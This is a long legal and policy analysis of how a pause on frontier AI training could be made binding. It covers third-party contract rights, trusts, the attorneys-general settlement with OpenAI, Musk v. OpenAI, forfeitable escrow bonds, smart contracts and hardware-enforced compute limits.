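Over a longer period, researchers could collect every request to lift a government limit on AI and compare how different kinds of agencies responded. If agencies that buy AI granted 80% of requests and other agencies granted 50%, a study would need about 40 requests to each kind of agency to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The study would also have to record how close the nearest rival was, as with investors.

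## Can an outsider's legal right block a release?

An investor or a government may want the pause to end as much as the developer does, so the pause may depend on an outsider with a legal right to stop them both from ending it. Suppose the contract names a safety charity and says the pause cannot end early without its consent. A month after the pause begins, the developer and the holder sign a release without telling the charity. Contract law determines whether that release is valid. The parties could also protect the pause with a trust, which has different weaknesses.

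### Who can enforce a contract made by others

Most American courts start from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement is not itself law, but courts often adopt its rules. Section 302 separates intended beneficiaries, who can enforce a contract made by others, from incidental beneficiaries, who cannot. An outsider is an intended beneficiary if it meets two conditions:

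1. Giving it a right to the performance is an appropriate way to carry out what the contracting parties intended.
2. Either the performance will pay a debt that the holder owes it, or the circumstances show that the holder means to give it the benefit of the performance.

The RVCC textbook chapter *Third-Party Rights* gives the example of an uncle who contracts with a father to support the father's child. The child can sue the uncle because the father already had a duty to provide that support.

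A pause protects almost everyone, but nearly all of them would be incidental beneficiaries. The charity's position is better but still uncertain, because the pause protects the public and gives the charity very little. The drafters can remove most of this doubt by stating in the contract that the charity may sue in its own name to enforce the pause.

It shouldn't matter that the developer is promising not to do something. New York Appellate Digest's *Criteria for an Intended Third-Party Beneficiary of a Contract Explained* describes a contract in which power companies agreed to stop challenging their property tax assessments. A school district that was not a party to the contract sued them for breaking that promise, and an appeals court let the case continue. The ruling came early in the case and did not decide who should win.

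### When the charity's right becomes fixed

An intended beneficiary does not automatically have a veto. Under section 311 of the Restatement, the developer and the holder can still cancel the charity's right by agreement unless the charity, before learning of the cancellation, sues to enforce the promise, accepts it at the request of the developer or the holder, or significantly changes its own position because it justifiably relied on it.

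Some courts used to protect outsiders more strongly. In Illinois, a beneficiary's right became fixed as soon as the parties signed. Williston's *The Law of Contracts* justifies such protection on the grounds that taking back the promise resembles revoking a gift. But in 1997 the Illinois Supreme Court adopted section 311 instead, because it thought the old rule restricted the parties' freedom to contract, according to Casebriefs. The default rule therefore favors the two parties over a charity that relies on it.

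In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term is meant to benefit the outsider and the contract doesn't show that the parties intended otherwise. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description. Section 2 limits the parties' power to cancel, using slightly different tests from the American ones.

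| What the charity does before the release | Restatement, section 311 | UK Act, section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The parties can cancel | The parties can cancel |
| Writes to the developer, unprompted, to accept | The parties can cancel | Its right is fixed once the developer receives the letter |
| Accepts because the developer or holder asked it to | Its right is fixed | Its right is fixed once the developer receives its acceptance |
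| Hires staff to monitor the pause | Its right is fixed if the reliance is significant and justified | Its right is fixed if the developer knew of the reliance or should have foreseen it |
| Sues the developer | Its right is fixed | Its right is fixed, since the claim tells the developer that it accepts |

The difference matters most to a charity that first learns of the contract from the news. In England, the charity can secure its veto with one letter, but an American court that followed section 311 would give the same letter no effect.

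### Making the right irrevocable from the first day

Under section 311, the drafters can state in the contract from the start that nobody may cancel the charity's right without its consent. The textbook chapter *Third-Party Beneficiaries* treats such a term as an exception to the parties' usual power to cancel that right. Judge Cardozo's ruling on clauses that forbid change does not defeat the term, because the right belongs to the charity.

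The English Act also lets a contract set its own rules for when the outsider must consent, or let the parties cancel without consent. English lawyers routinely include a clause in commercial contracts that allows cancellation without consent. If someone copied the standard wording into a pause contract, the charity would lose its veto.

In California, where the largest US developers have their headquarters, the Civil Code lets a beneficiary enforce a contract made expressly for its benefit "at any time before the parties thereto rescind it". A developer could argue that this wording lets the parties cancel even if the contract says they can't. The charity would have a good counterargument if it had already accepted or relied on the promise, but it would be safer to avoid the dispute.

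The simplest way to avoid this problem is for the charity to sign the contract. The charity would then hold a promise made directly to it, and no court would need to decide whether it was an intended beneficiary or when its right became fixed. Page's *The Law Of Contracts* states that two parties to a three-party agreement cannot change it to the third's disadvantage. The charity should give something in return, such as a promise to monitor the pause.

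If the developer makes one promise to the holder and the charity jointly, the Restatement generally allows either of them to release the developer from it. If the release violated the holder's duty to the charity, the charity could ask a court to undo it, but the release might stand if the developer had paid for it in good faith. The contract should instead contain two separate promises to pause, one to the holder and one to the charity, so that the holder can give up only its own.

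### What a veto does not protect against

A developer and a holder could try to end the contract without cancelling it. Under section 309 of the Restatement, a beneficiary's right generally ends if the contract stops binding the developer because the holder has not performed. Suppose the holder is an investor that promised $5 billion in return for the pause, and both sides now want the pause to end. The investor withholds the last $500 million, the developer declares that this serious breach frees it from the contract, and neither objects. A charity that could prove collusion might persuade a court to ignore the maneuver. The contract can prevent this by requiring the developer to stay paused even if the holder fails to pay.

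The charity also needs an injunction, a court order to stop the training. If the developer resumes training, the charity has lost little or no money, so a court that awarded only damages might give it a nominal sum. English courts usually grant an injunction when somebody breaks a clear promise not to do something. American judges have more discretion and weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. A developer would point to its idle data centers and foreign rivals. The government might support the developer, and judges often defer to the government on national security.

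A charity that has suffered no loss may be unable to sue in an American federal court, because the Constitution limits those courts to people with a concrete injury. In *Dinerstein v. Google* (2023), a patient objected to a hospital's sharing of anonymized medical records with Google but could not show any resulting harm, and a federal appeals court held that a broken contract is not enough by itself. State courts do not have to follow this federal rule, so a pause contract should send disputes to a suitable state court or to arbitration.

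If the holder sold an invalid release, section 311 would let the charity claim the fee the holder received. The charity should hesitate to take it, because the developer's duty is reduced by the amount the charity accepts.

If a charity with the right to block a release agrees to it instead, the pause ends, and the public has no claim under the contract. Banning payments for consent, as discussed above, removes only one motive for agreeing. The charity's directors might sincerely decide that the pause has become harmful, or allies of the developer might join the board. The charity could also merge with another organization or close, so the contract should name a successor.

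A donor can strengthen the charity's veto. Suppose a foundation gives the charity $10 million on condition that the charity never consents to a release before an adjudicator finds that the developer has met the safety conditions. In California, a donor can sue to enforce such a condition. In a 2005 case, a donor who had endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, sued, claiming that the university had not appointed a qualified person. The university argued that only the attorney general could enforce a charitable gift, but the court disagreed. However, the foundation would be suing the charity, and the lawsuit might come too late to undo a release that the developer had already relied on.

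### When the holder is a government

A charity has a harder time enforcing a contract made by a government. Nearly every government contract is supposed to help the public, and courts don't want to let every member of the public sue when one is broken. Section 313 of the Restatement applies the ordinary rules to these contracts only where they fit the policy of the law behind the contract. A company that promises a government it will serve the public is generally not liable to individuals for the consequences of failing to do so, unless the contract provides for that liability.

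In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), residents of a poor area of East Los Angeles sued companies that had taken federal money to train and hire unemployed people there, alleging that the companies had not done so. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim, even though the contracts were plainly meant to help people like them. Nothing in the contracts made the companies liable to the residents, and the court saw the promised jobs as a means to a public purpose rather than a gift to those individuals.

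The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011). Federal law caps the prices that drug manufacturers charge hospitals and clinics that mainly serve the poor, and the manufacturers sign agreements with the federal government to respect the caps. Santa Clara County, which ran several of these facilities, sued Astra and eight other manufacturers for overcharging. A federal appeals court held that the county could sue as a beneficiary of the agreements, but the Supreme Court reversed 8–0 (SCOTUSblog, *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County*). The agreements were standard forms that nobody negotiated, and they only repeated duties in the statute. Congress had left enforcement of the statute to the government, and the county could not get around that choice by suing on the contract.

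A pause contract that names a charity and gives it the right to sue would be much stronger than the agreements in either case. A freely negotiated contract would also be easier to defend than a standard form. But if Congress required every frontier developer to sign the same pause agreement with a federal agency, a charity would be in a position close to Santa Clara County's unless the statute itself let it sue.

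The charity's chance of blocking the release would also depend on whom it had to sue. A claim against the developer could go to an ordinary court. Large contract claims against the federal government usually go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but seldom orders anyone to act. The developer might therefore argue that no case about the release can proceed without the government.

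### When people can end an "irrevocable" trust

In a trust, a person called the settlor transfers property to a trustee, who must use it for named beneficiaries or for a stated purpose. A contractual right counts as property, so the developer could make its promise to a trustee, who would hold the right to enforce it. If the trust document forbade the trustee to grant an early release and the developer knew this, the developer could not safely rely on a release the trustee granted anyway.

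An "irrevocable" trust is usually one that only the settlor, the person who created it, cannot cancel alone. In *Saunders v. Vautier* (1841), a man had left stock in trust for a great-nephew, who was to receive it and the accumulated dividends at 25. The great-nephew asked for it at 21, and the English court gave it to him because nobody else had any interest in it. Under the resulting rule, adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to everything in a trust can agree to end it, whatever the settlor wanted.

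American courts give the settlor's wishes more weight. In *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), a father's will gave his son $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. The son, who was under 25, asked for all of it at once. The highest court in Massachusetts refused because the father had deliberately spread out the payments. Under the Claflin rule, beneficiaries cannot end a trust early if doing so would defeat one of its material purposes.

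The Claflin rule gives much less protection if the settlor is alive and agrees with the beneficiaries. Section 411 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that more than 30 states have adopted with variations, lets the settlor and all the beneficiaries end an irrevocable trust even if doing so defeats a material purpose. Some states also require a court's approval. California has not adopted the code but has a similar rule.

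If a developer created the trust and named its investor as the only beneficiary, the two could end the trust together, much as they could sign a mutual release. Adding the charity as a beneficiary would make the charity's consent necessary too, but this is no better than making it a party to the contract.

### Trusts without named beneficiaries

A purpose trust avoids this problem because it has no beneficiaries who could agree to end it, but that also means somebody else has to enforce it. Delaware allows the trust document to name an enforcer. If it names nobody, the state's Court of Chancery can appoint one, and a person with an interest in the trust's purpose can ask it to. Anthropic's trust gives enforcement rights to the company and long-standing stockholders. If a pause trust likewise named the developer or its investors, the people who want a release would also control any lawsuit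 to enforce the pause. The drafters should instead name an independent enforcer and say who will replace it.

A charitable trust must have a purpose that benefits the community, and the state attorney general can sue to protect that purpose. Section 411 does not apply to charitable trusts, so the settlor and a friendly charity cannot end one just by agreeing to. A court can redirect the trust if its purpose becomes unlawful, impossible, impractical or wasteful. That power is useful if a pause has stopped doing any good, but a government that made the pause illegal could also rely on it.

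Some private parties can also enforce charitable trusts. The Restatement (Third) of Trusts limits the right to sue to public officials, trustees, settlors and people with a "special interest" in the trust. Ordinary members of the public have no such interest, but the trust document can create one for a charity by giving it an express power to advise or control the trustee. A safety charity with that power would have a good claim to sue if the trustee let the pause lapse.

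The settlor's right to sue adds nothing if the settlor is the developer, because a developer would not sue to keep itself paused. A foundation or a wealthy individual who wants the pause to last would be a more useful settlor.

### What the attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

OpenAI's restructuring is the best available test of public enforcement. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In December 2024 it proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and OpenAI agreed in 2025 to keep the nonprofit in charge of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's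 beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms with OpenAI in that state:

- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them, for as long as it holds a special class of shares.
- On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
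- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model passes the company's risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company.
- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission, control or headquarters, or to a loss of its own right to choose directors.

Delaware obtained similar commitments. California's attorney general can sue in San Francisco Superior Court if OpenAI breaks a term of the California agreement. The attorneys general of both states can also sue if the nonprofit's directors neglect their duty to the mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by critics of the original proposal, argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee released a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

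This is the closest thing to a legally protected halt at any major developer, but it has gaps. The committee can halt a release, but nothing in the agreement requires it to when a model fails a test. The agreement also gives the committee a right to approve the company's actions on safety in "model development and deployment", which might cover training, but the document defining the committee's powers was not public when the critics wrote. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI is more like a pause, but the critics point out that it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation and so does not legally bind the company.

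Most of the agreement's protections against change are requirements to give notice. If the nonprofit decided to give up control of the company, California's attorney general would have at least 21 days to review the decision and, if necessary, ask a court to block it, but the agreement gives the attorney general no veto. The committee's approval right is in a separate contract between the nonprofit and the company, which they can amend as long as they promptly send the attorney general any important change. When the restructuring closed, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so nearly the same people could approve an amendment for both sides.

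The nonprofit also gains when the company grows. It received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, so a 3% rise in the share price would add about $3.9 billion to the value of its stake. It will receive more shares if the price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and the critics worry that this gives it a reason to prefer speed.

OpenAI and the attorney general can end the California agreement by written consent. A later attorney general who cared more about jobs than safety could release OpenAI from it, and the public could not use contract law to object. California has an economic interest in OpenAI's success. According to the agreement, the company provides thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state. The same notice period protects the location of OpenAI's headquarters and the company's mission. The separate Delaware commitments make a complete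 release harder, because a second official would have to agree.

Neither attorney general has to wait for OpenAI to break the agreement before acting, since each keeps their ordinary power over charities. But courts rarely order an attorney general to bring a case. The attorneys general improved OpenAI's original plan a great deal while the company still needed them not to object. They will have less bargaining power in a later dispute over one dangerous model, when they would have to go to court.

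### How *Musk v. OpenAI* ended

Elon Musk's lawsuit tested whether a private donor could do what the attorneys general had chosen not to. Musk cofounded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and sued in August 2024. He claimed he had given the money on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. By the time of the trial, he owned a competing AI company.

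The court had to decide who may enforce a charitable purpose. OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had no right to bring the claim (standing), partly because his cash had come through donor-advised funds, which take legal ownership of a donor's money and then give it to charities on the donor's advice. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument in January 2026. Her order, in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman* (2026), held that Musk could sue as the settlor, or creator, of the alleged trust and also had a special interest in it. She relied partly on a 1964 California decision that had let some of a medical college's trustees sue over its use of charitable assets. That court thought too much misconduct would go unchallenged if only the attorney general could sue.

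The ruling gave Musk only limited help. It covered a trust that he claimed to have created with his own gifts. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2026), the judge had already dismissed claims he brought on behalf of the OpenAI nonprofit because he lacked standing to seek remedies for it. She also left open whether his donations had created a trust at all. A gift for a specific purpose can create one, but a gift for a charity's general purposes does not, and the evidence about Musk's conditions was in dispute. The two sides were still arguing over the legal basis for his claim during the trial, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026).

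A filing deadline decided the case instead. On May 18, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the charitable trust claim. The jury also rejected as too late the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its obligations. It never considered whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, the Daily Journal noted. Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. SFist (2026) reported on the day of the verdict that an antitrust part of the case was still undecided.

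The case's timing is more worrying for a pause than its result. The trial verdict came 21 months after Musk sued, which is longer than most pauses would last, so an outsider needs an injunction at the start. Musk asked for one, and the judge refused in March 2025. She indicated she would probably have blocked OpenAI's plan if it had been clear that the donations created a trust (Fortune (2025)). An outsider with an explicit written right to enforce a pause would avoid that doubt.

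The deadline would also matter if a holder loosened a pause gradually. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed so slowly that he could not have known the full extent of the change until 2023, but the jury disagreed. A pause contract should require the developer to notify the charity in writing of every proposed waiver, modification or release, and should prevent any of them from taking effect for at least 30 days. The charity could then go to court while the pause was still in force. Under section 311, though, a charity that learns of a release before its right becomes irrevocable can no longer make it irrevocable, so the notice clause is useful only if the right is already irrevocable.

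The University of Western Australia's academic comment *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. That conclusion is fair for someone relying on years-old emails and conversations, but less persuasive for an organization that has a signed contract and exists to monitor a pause.

### Whose consent each structure requires

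The table assumes that the trigger has occurred and that the developer and any holder both want to resume before the developer has met the conditions for lifting the pause.

| Structure | Whose consent lifts the pause early | Who could challenge a release without it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with no outsider | Developer and holder | Nobody else |
| Contract naming a charity whose right is not yet fixed | Developer and holder | Nobody else |
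| Contract giving a charity an irrevocable right | Developer, holder and charity | The charity |
| Contract the charity signs, with its own separate promise | Developer, holder and charity | The charity |
| Trust with named beneficiaries | Settlor and all beneficiaries, in many US states | Any beneficiary who did not agree |
| Purpose trust that forbids early release | Probably a court, though the settlor and enforcer might be able to agree | The named or court-appointed enforcer |
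| Charitable trust that forbids early release | A court | The attorney general, a co-trustee, the settlor or someone with a special interest |
| Agreement with an attorney general, on the California model | Developer and attorney general | Nobody else under the agreement |

A contract that the charity signs is the easiest of these options to enforce, and it needs no new legal theory. However, the charity can change its mind. A charitable trust fixes that by involving a court, but enforcing it would be slower and depend more on public officials. The two can be combined by placing the developer's promise to the charity in a charitable trust whose terms forbid the trustee to give it up early.

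No court has ruled on a pause contract, so much of this analysis rests on analogy. Courts have not decided whether a safety charity can get an order stopping a frontier training run, or how they would weigh that order against a claim that a foreign rival was about to take the lead. It is also unsettled whether the US government can give a private charity a binding veto over the government's own decision to release a developer from a pause. Such a veto is doubtful because courts are reluctant to let governments contract away future policy. Enforcing a pause probably counts as a charitable purpose because it aims to protect the public, but a judge might treat a trust that a developer created to win investment or a permit as a private arrangement. No court has yet ruled on what California's agreement with OpenAI requires the Safety and Security Committee to do when a model is dangerous, or on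 whether an attorney general could make the committee halt the model's release.

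## Can the money be put beyond both parties' reach?

A legal right to block a release helps only if somebody goes to court and wins in time. The bond could protect the pause more directly if the developer forfeited it for resuming early, even with the holder's permission. The two parties could still cancel the pause, but it would cost them $10 billion. This works only if they have no way to get the money back.

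### What "irrevocable" usually means

In an ordinary escrow, the developer transfers the money to a neutral agent, usually a bank, under an agreement that the developer, the holder and the agent all sign. The agent typically pays out when it receives instructions signed by both the developer and the holder, or when one of them presents a final court order or arbitration award. Agents insist on such terms because they charge small fees and don't want to be liable for deciding disputes.

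If the agreement calls the deposit irrevocable, that usually means only that the developer cannot withdraw it alone. If the developer and the holder sign a joint instruction the day after the trigger occurs, the agent has to return all $10 billion. They can also amend the agreement to change when the agent pays. The agent may have to sign the amendment too, but it has no reason to refuse.

A standby letter of credit has a similar gap. The developer's bank promises to pay the holder on receiving certain documents, such as a signed statement that the developer has broken the pause. If the documents appear to comply, the bank must pay within seven business days, even if the developer objects. It pays with its own money and then recovers the amount from the developer.

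Article 5 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted, governs these letters. A letter can be revoked only if its terms allow it, and a cancellation doesn't affect the holder's rights unless the holder consents. These rules protect the holder against the developer and the bank, but they don't require the holder to ask for the money. A holder that wants development to resume can leave the statement unsigned until the letter expires. Under Article 5, a letter with no stated end date expires after one year, which could be long before the trigger occurs.

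### Terms that remove joint release

An escrow agreement can take away the parties' power over the money with terms like these:

1. The agent ignores all instructions from the developer and the holder, and pays only on a written finding by an independent adjudicator.
2. If the adjudicator finds that the developer resumed before meeting the conditions for lifting the pause, the bond goes to an outside recipient, such as a charity. The holder's consent makes no difference.
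3. If the adjudicator finds that the developer met those conditions, or that the contract ended without the trigger occurring, the bond returns to the developer.
4. Nobody can amend these terms or replace the adjudicator, except that a named body fills a vacancy.

Two parties can normally remove a clause that forbids changes to their contract, so the recipient needs its own right to the money, either through a trust or by signing the agreement. The recipient must also be unable to give up that right, or the parties could pay it much less than $10 billion to do so.

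A letter of credit can work the same way. The bank would promise to pay the outside recipient and would require only one document, the adjudicator's finding. The recipient would need a legal duty to claim the money.

The agreement also has to cover what happens if the adjudicator never reaches a decision. If the money returned to the developer on a fixed date, the developer and the holder would gain by delaying the hearing. If it went to the charity, a deadlock could cost an obedient developer $10 billion. It is safer for the agent to keep the money until an adjudicator decides, with a short deadline for replacing any adjudicator who doesn't.

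The developer might still recover most of a forfeited bond through a secret deal with the charity that receives it. If the charity agreed to return $9 billion of a $10 billion bond, breaking the pause would cost the developer only $1 billion, and the charity would still be $1 billion richer than if the pause had lasted. One protection is to name a hundred possible recipients and choose among them by lot after the forfeit, so that the developer doesn't know beforehand whom to approach.

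### How a backer can repay the forfeit

Even if the charity keeps every dollar, someone else can cover the developer's loss. With B at $10 billion and V at $6 billion, a developer that resumes early is $4 billion worse off. An investor that would gain from the resumption can pay the developer at least that much, and will pay up to its own gain, G. Nobody has to amend the pause contract or touch the escrow.

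| Investor's gain, G | Least the developer needs, B − V | Most the investor will pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion | The bond holds |
| $4 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion | Neither side gains by resuming |
| $5 billion | $4 billion | $5 billion | The bond fails |

In the last case, a payment of $4.5 billion leaves the developer and the investor each $0.5 billion better off. Repayment is worthwhile for both whenever G is greater than B − V, so the bond prevents it only if:

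B > V + G

A larger bond can't prevent an ordinary mutual release, but its size does matter if the money goes to an outsider regardless of what the holder agrees to. The bond then has to exceed what the developer and its backers together stand to gain, not just the developer's gain.

G must include the gains of everyone who might contribute. If an investor, a chip supplier and a cloud provider would each gain $2 billion, G is $6 billion, V + G is $12 billion, and a $10 billion bond is too small. A government that wants development to resume could contribute too, perhaps through a generous contract. But part of a shareholder's gain is its share of the developer's own gain, V, so adding the two in full overstates the bond required, which is safer than understating it.

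The parties set the bond when they sign, but it has to exceed V + G at the time the trigger occurs. If a rival catches up in the meantime and raises V to $9 billion and G to $4 billion, the bond has to be larger than $13 billion. It must be even larger if the developer might escape detection. If the adjudicator has an 80% chance of discovering an early resumption, a $10 billion bond costs the developer $8 billion on average, which only equals V + G in the running example.

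The contract could ban repayment, or require the developer to pass any repayment on to the charity. Either rule would catch an open promise to cover the forfeit, but backers can disguise repayment as ordinary business. They might overpay for new shares, give the developer a discount on computing, or forgive a debt. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic's share offering in November included a $26 billion private placement with strategic partners. Those partners paid the same price as the public. If they had paid $26 billion for shares worth $21.5 billion, the extra $4.5 billion would have been enough to repay the developer in the example.

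A public share price makes that disguise easy to spot, but large computing contracts have no comparable public price. The adjudicator would therefore need the right to inspect dealings between the developer and its main backers, including those made shortly before the breach. A developer would want its compensation early, or in a binding contract, because a backer has less reason to pay once it has gained from the resumption.

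### Whether developers could afford a large enough bond

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in liquidity on September 30, 2026, including cash, short-term investments and an available credit line (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its share offering has since raised more than $100 billion, and the company was worth about $1.4 trillion in early December (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

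Information about OpenAI's cash is less reliable. *OpenAI账面超千亿现金，照现在的烧钱速度还能撑多久？* (慢富生活, 2026), a Chinese article labeled as AI-generated, reports more than $100 billion at the end of September and credits the news agency Cailian Press.

The table compares these sums with the amount a bond would have to exceed. The last two rows include only the gain to Anthropic's shareholders if resuming raised the company's value, and use $100 billion for OpenAI's cash.

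| Situation | Joint gain | Share of Anthropic's liquidity | Share of OpenAI's cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | $8 billion | 5% | 8% |
| A rival catches up | $13 billion | 9% | 13% |
| Resuming adds 1% to a $1.4 trillion value | $14 billion | 10% | 14% |
| Resuming adds 10% to that value | $140 billion | 95% | 140% |

Both companies could afford a $10 billion bond, but it might be too small, since even a 1% change in Anthropic's value is worth more. If investors believed a pause would decide who led the industry, the required bond could exceed all the cash a developer had.

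Much of that cash is already committed. Anthropic's spending commitments total $895.4 billion, of which about $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Some of the contracts require payment even for capacity that Anthropic doesn't use, so a pause could reduce its revenue without reducing those bills. About $213.8 billion is more flexible, either because Anthropic can terminate the arrangements or because they depend on conditions not yet met.

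OpenAI has less money to spare. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. A $10 billion bond would equal three months of the cash use forecast for 2027, or half of the $20 billion funding round that, by Dina's account, OpenAI was still struggling to close. The forecasts also change quickly. 金融界's *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026) reports that in February OpenAI had expected to use $25 billion in 2026, so its estimate rose by $20 billion, twice the size of the bond, within ten months. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) describes a July presentation to investors that put longer-term spending on computing at $856 billion.

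Money in escrow still earns interest, so the yearly cost of a bond is much less than its face value. If a developer borrowed at 9%, the normal rate on Broadcom's notes from Anthropic, and the escrow earned 4%, a $10 billion bond would cost $500 million a year. A letter of credit might cost less, but several banks would probably have to share one of this size, and they would want collateral.

A developer could instead put its own newly issued shares in escrow. Their value would rise with the company's, so the bond would keep pace with much of the gain from resuming. If resuming made the company 10% more valuable, existing shareholders would lose overall if they gave up more than about 9.1% of the larger company, since 90.9% of 110 is 100. The charity should have to sell the shares soon after receiving them, because otherwise it too would profit from faster development. Backers other than shareholders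 could still cover the loss, so the bond would need to be larger if suppliers or a government had much to gain.

### Smart contracts and the need for a report

The parties might pressure employees of the company that acts as escrow agent. A smart contract replaces that company with a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep and check. A program with a time lock holds the money until a set date and blocks any earlier withdrawal, even if both parties request it.

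A time lock alone isn't enough for a pause, because the payout also depends on whether the trigger has occurred and whether the developer has resumed training. The program can't monitor a data center, so it relies on an oracle, a person or system that reports outside facts to it. For example, the program might send the bond to the charity if five of nine appointed inspectors report a breach. This removes the escrow agent, but the contract still needs adjudicators, and if the developer and the holder can influence five of the inspectors, they control the money.

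*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a more flexible system for AI agents that work for people or companies. An agent must supply a mathematical proof that each action respects the contract, and a program called the Airlock checks the proof before allowing the action. In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights of hotels and obtain a visa. The Airlock holds a €300 payment and releases it once the agent proves that the bookings and the visa are in place, without asking the family for further approval. If the visa office refuses or 30 days pass, the family gets a refund.

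Some terms require judgment, such as whether a hotel is good enough. For these, the parties appoint an "expert" when they sign and treat its verdict as true. The expert can be a particular AI model with a fixed prompt. A pause contract could appoint a fixed model to assess the developer's safeguards, and neither party could later replace it with a more lenient one. However, an AI developer would be unusually good at writing a safety report that a known model would approve.

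Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the agreed limits hold whatever the agent tries, provided that the proof checker, the Airlock and the Airlock's description of the outside world are correct. The last condition is the hardest to meet in a pause. The Airlock can control a payment or a booking because the agent has to go through it, but a developer could train a model on computers outside the Airlock's control. Like arbitration, the design is also meant mainly for parties with opposing interests.

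### The 2016 reversal on Ethereum

People can also reverse what an automated lock has done. In spring 2016, an investment fund called The DAO raised about $150 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and held it in a smart contract. On June 17, an attacker exploited a flaw that allowed repeated withdrawals before the program updated the balance. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million, but the fund's rules prevented anyone from spending it for several weeks.

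The program had worked as written, so some users argued that the result should stand. Most of the network disagreed, and on July 20 its operators adopted new software that moved the ether into a contract from which investors could reclaim it. The change is called a fork because a minority kept running the old version, now known as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the money.

A developer and a holder could not arrange a fork by themselves, because they would have to persuade most of the network. Ethereum's users have become less willing to intervene. In 2017, somebody accidentally froze more than 500,000 ether in wallets made by Parity, and the network never adopted a proposal to recover it. For a $10 billion bond, a bug in the program is probably a greater danger than a fork. Ether's price also changes sharply, and the companies that issue the main dollar-backed tokens can freeze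 them. An ordinary escrow with the terms above would be safer and easier to correct.

### Chips that hold their owner to a rule

With any bond, the developer can still resume if it accepts the loss. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes restraining the computing itself. It describes an AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. Opening the case would wipe the chip's secret keys and could disable it permanently.

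The design could support what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment, in which a chip's owner accepts a rule that they cannot remove for a fixed period, and others can verify this. For a pause, the rule might limit the total computation that goes into any one model. Each processor would record how much computation had gone into a result and pass the record along with it. The processors could then total this across thousands of chips and block any step that would exceed the limit. The chips could still run approved models for customers, so the developer would keep some of its revenue during the pause.

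Locking the chips would work well alongside a bond. The contract could require the developer to lock its chips for six months as soon as the trigger occurs, and to forfeit the bond if it doesn't. The bond would need to exceed V + G only on the day the trigger occurs. If a rival caught up three months later, the developer and its backers might be willing to pay far more than $10 billion to escape the commitment, but they would have no way to do so.

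The strength of the commitment depends on the rules for changing it. In this design, a chip's owner, a government or a group of states could have the power to set and update the chip's rules. If the developer and the holder could remove the limit by signing an update, they could cancel the commitment much as they would cancel a contract. An early version of the idea included permanent restrictions on later updates. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably not feasible at first, because it requires a layer of software that nobody can change and that is correct from the start. They also doubt that whoever controlled the rules would choose to give up that power.

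A developer could also use other chips. Much of the capacity Anthropic has ordered has yet to arrive, so a commitment that covered only its existing chips would weaken with each delivery. The contract would have to cover new and rented chips too. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that countries that make chips could gradually leave an agreement by going back to producing ordinary ones. A limit on computation can also miss a system that combines several smaller models.

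The April 2025 proposal was only a design. Some AI chips already had encryption features to build on, but these did not yet work for jobs spread across several chips. Petrie and colleagues expected that adequate physical security and verification could take several years, and that early versions would still need occasional inspections. If a pause contract were signed soon, this technology could at most support human inspectors.

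### Bankruptcy, courts and governments

If the developer goes bankrupt, its creditors may try to recover the bond by arguing that the developer gave it away for too little. A letter of credit is usually safer in a bankruptcy because the bank pays with its own money. American courts refuse to enforce penalties, meaning agreed sums out of proportion to the loss from a breach. A $10 billion forfeit would be open to challenge as a penalty if the holder had welcomed the breach.

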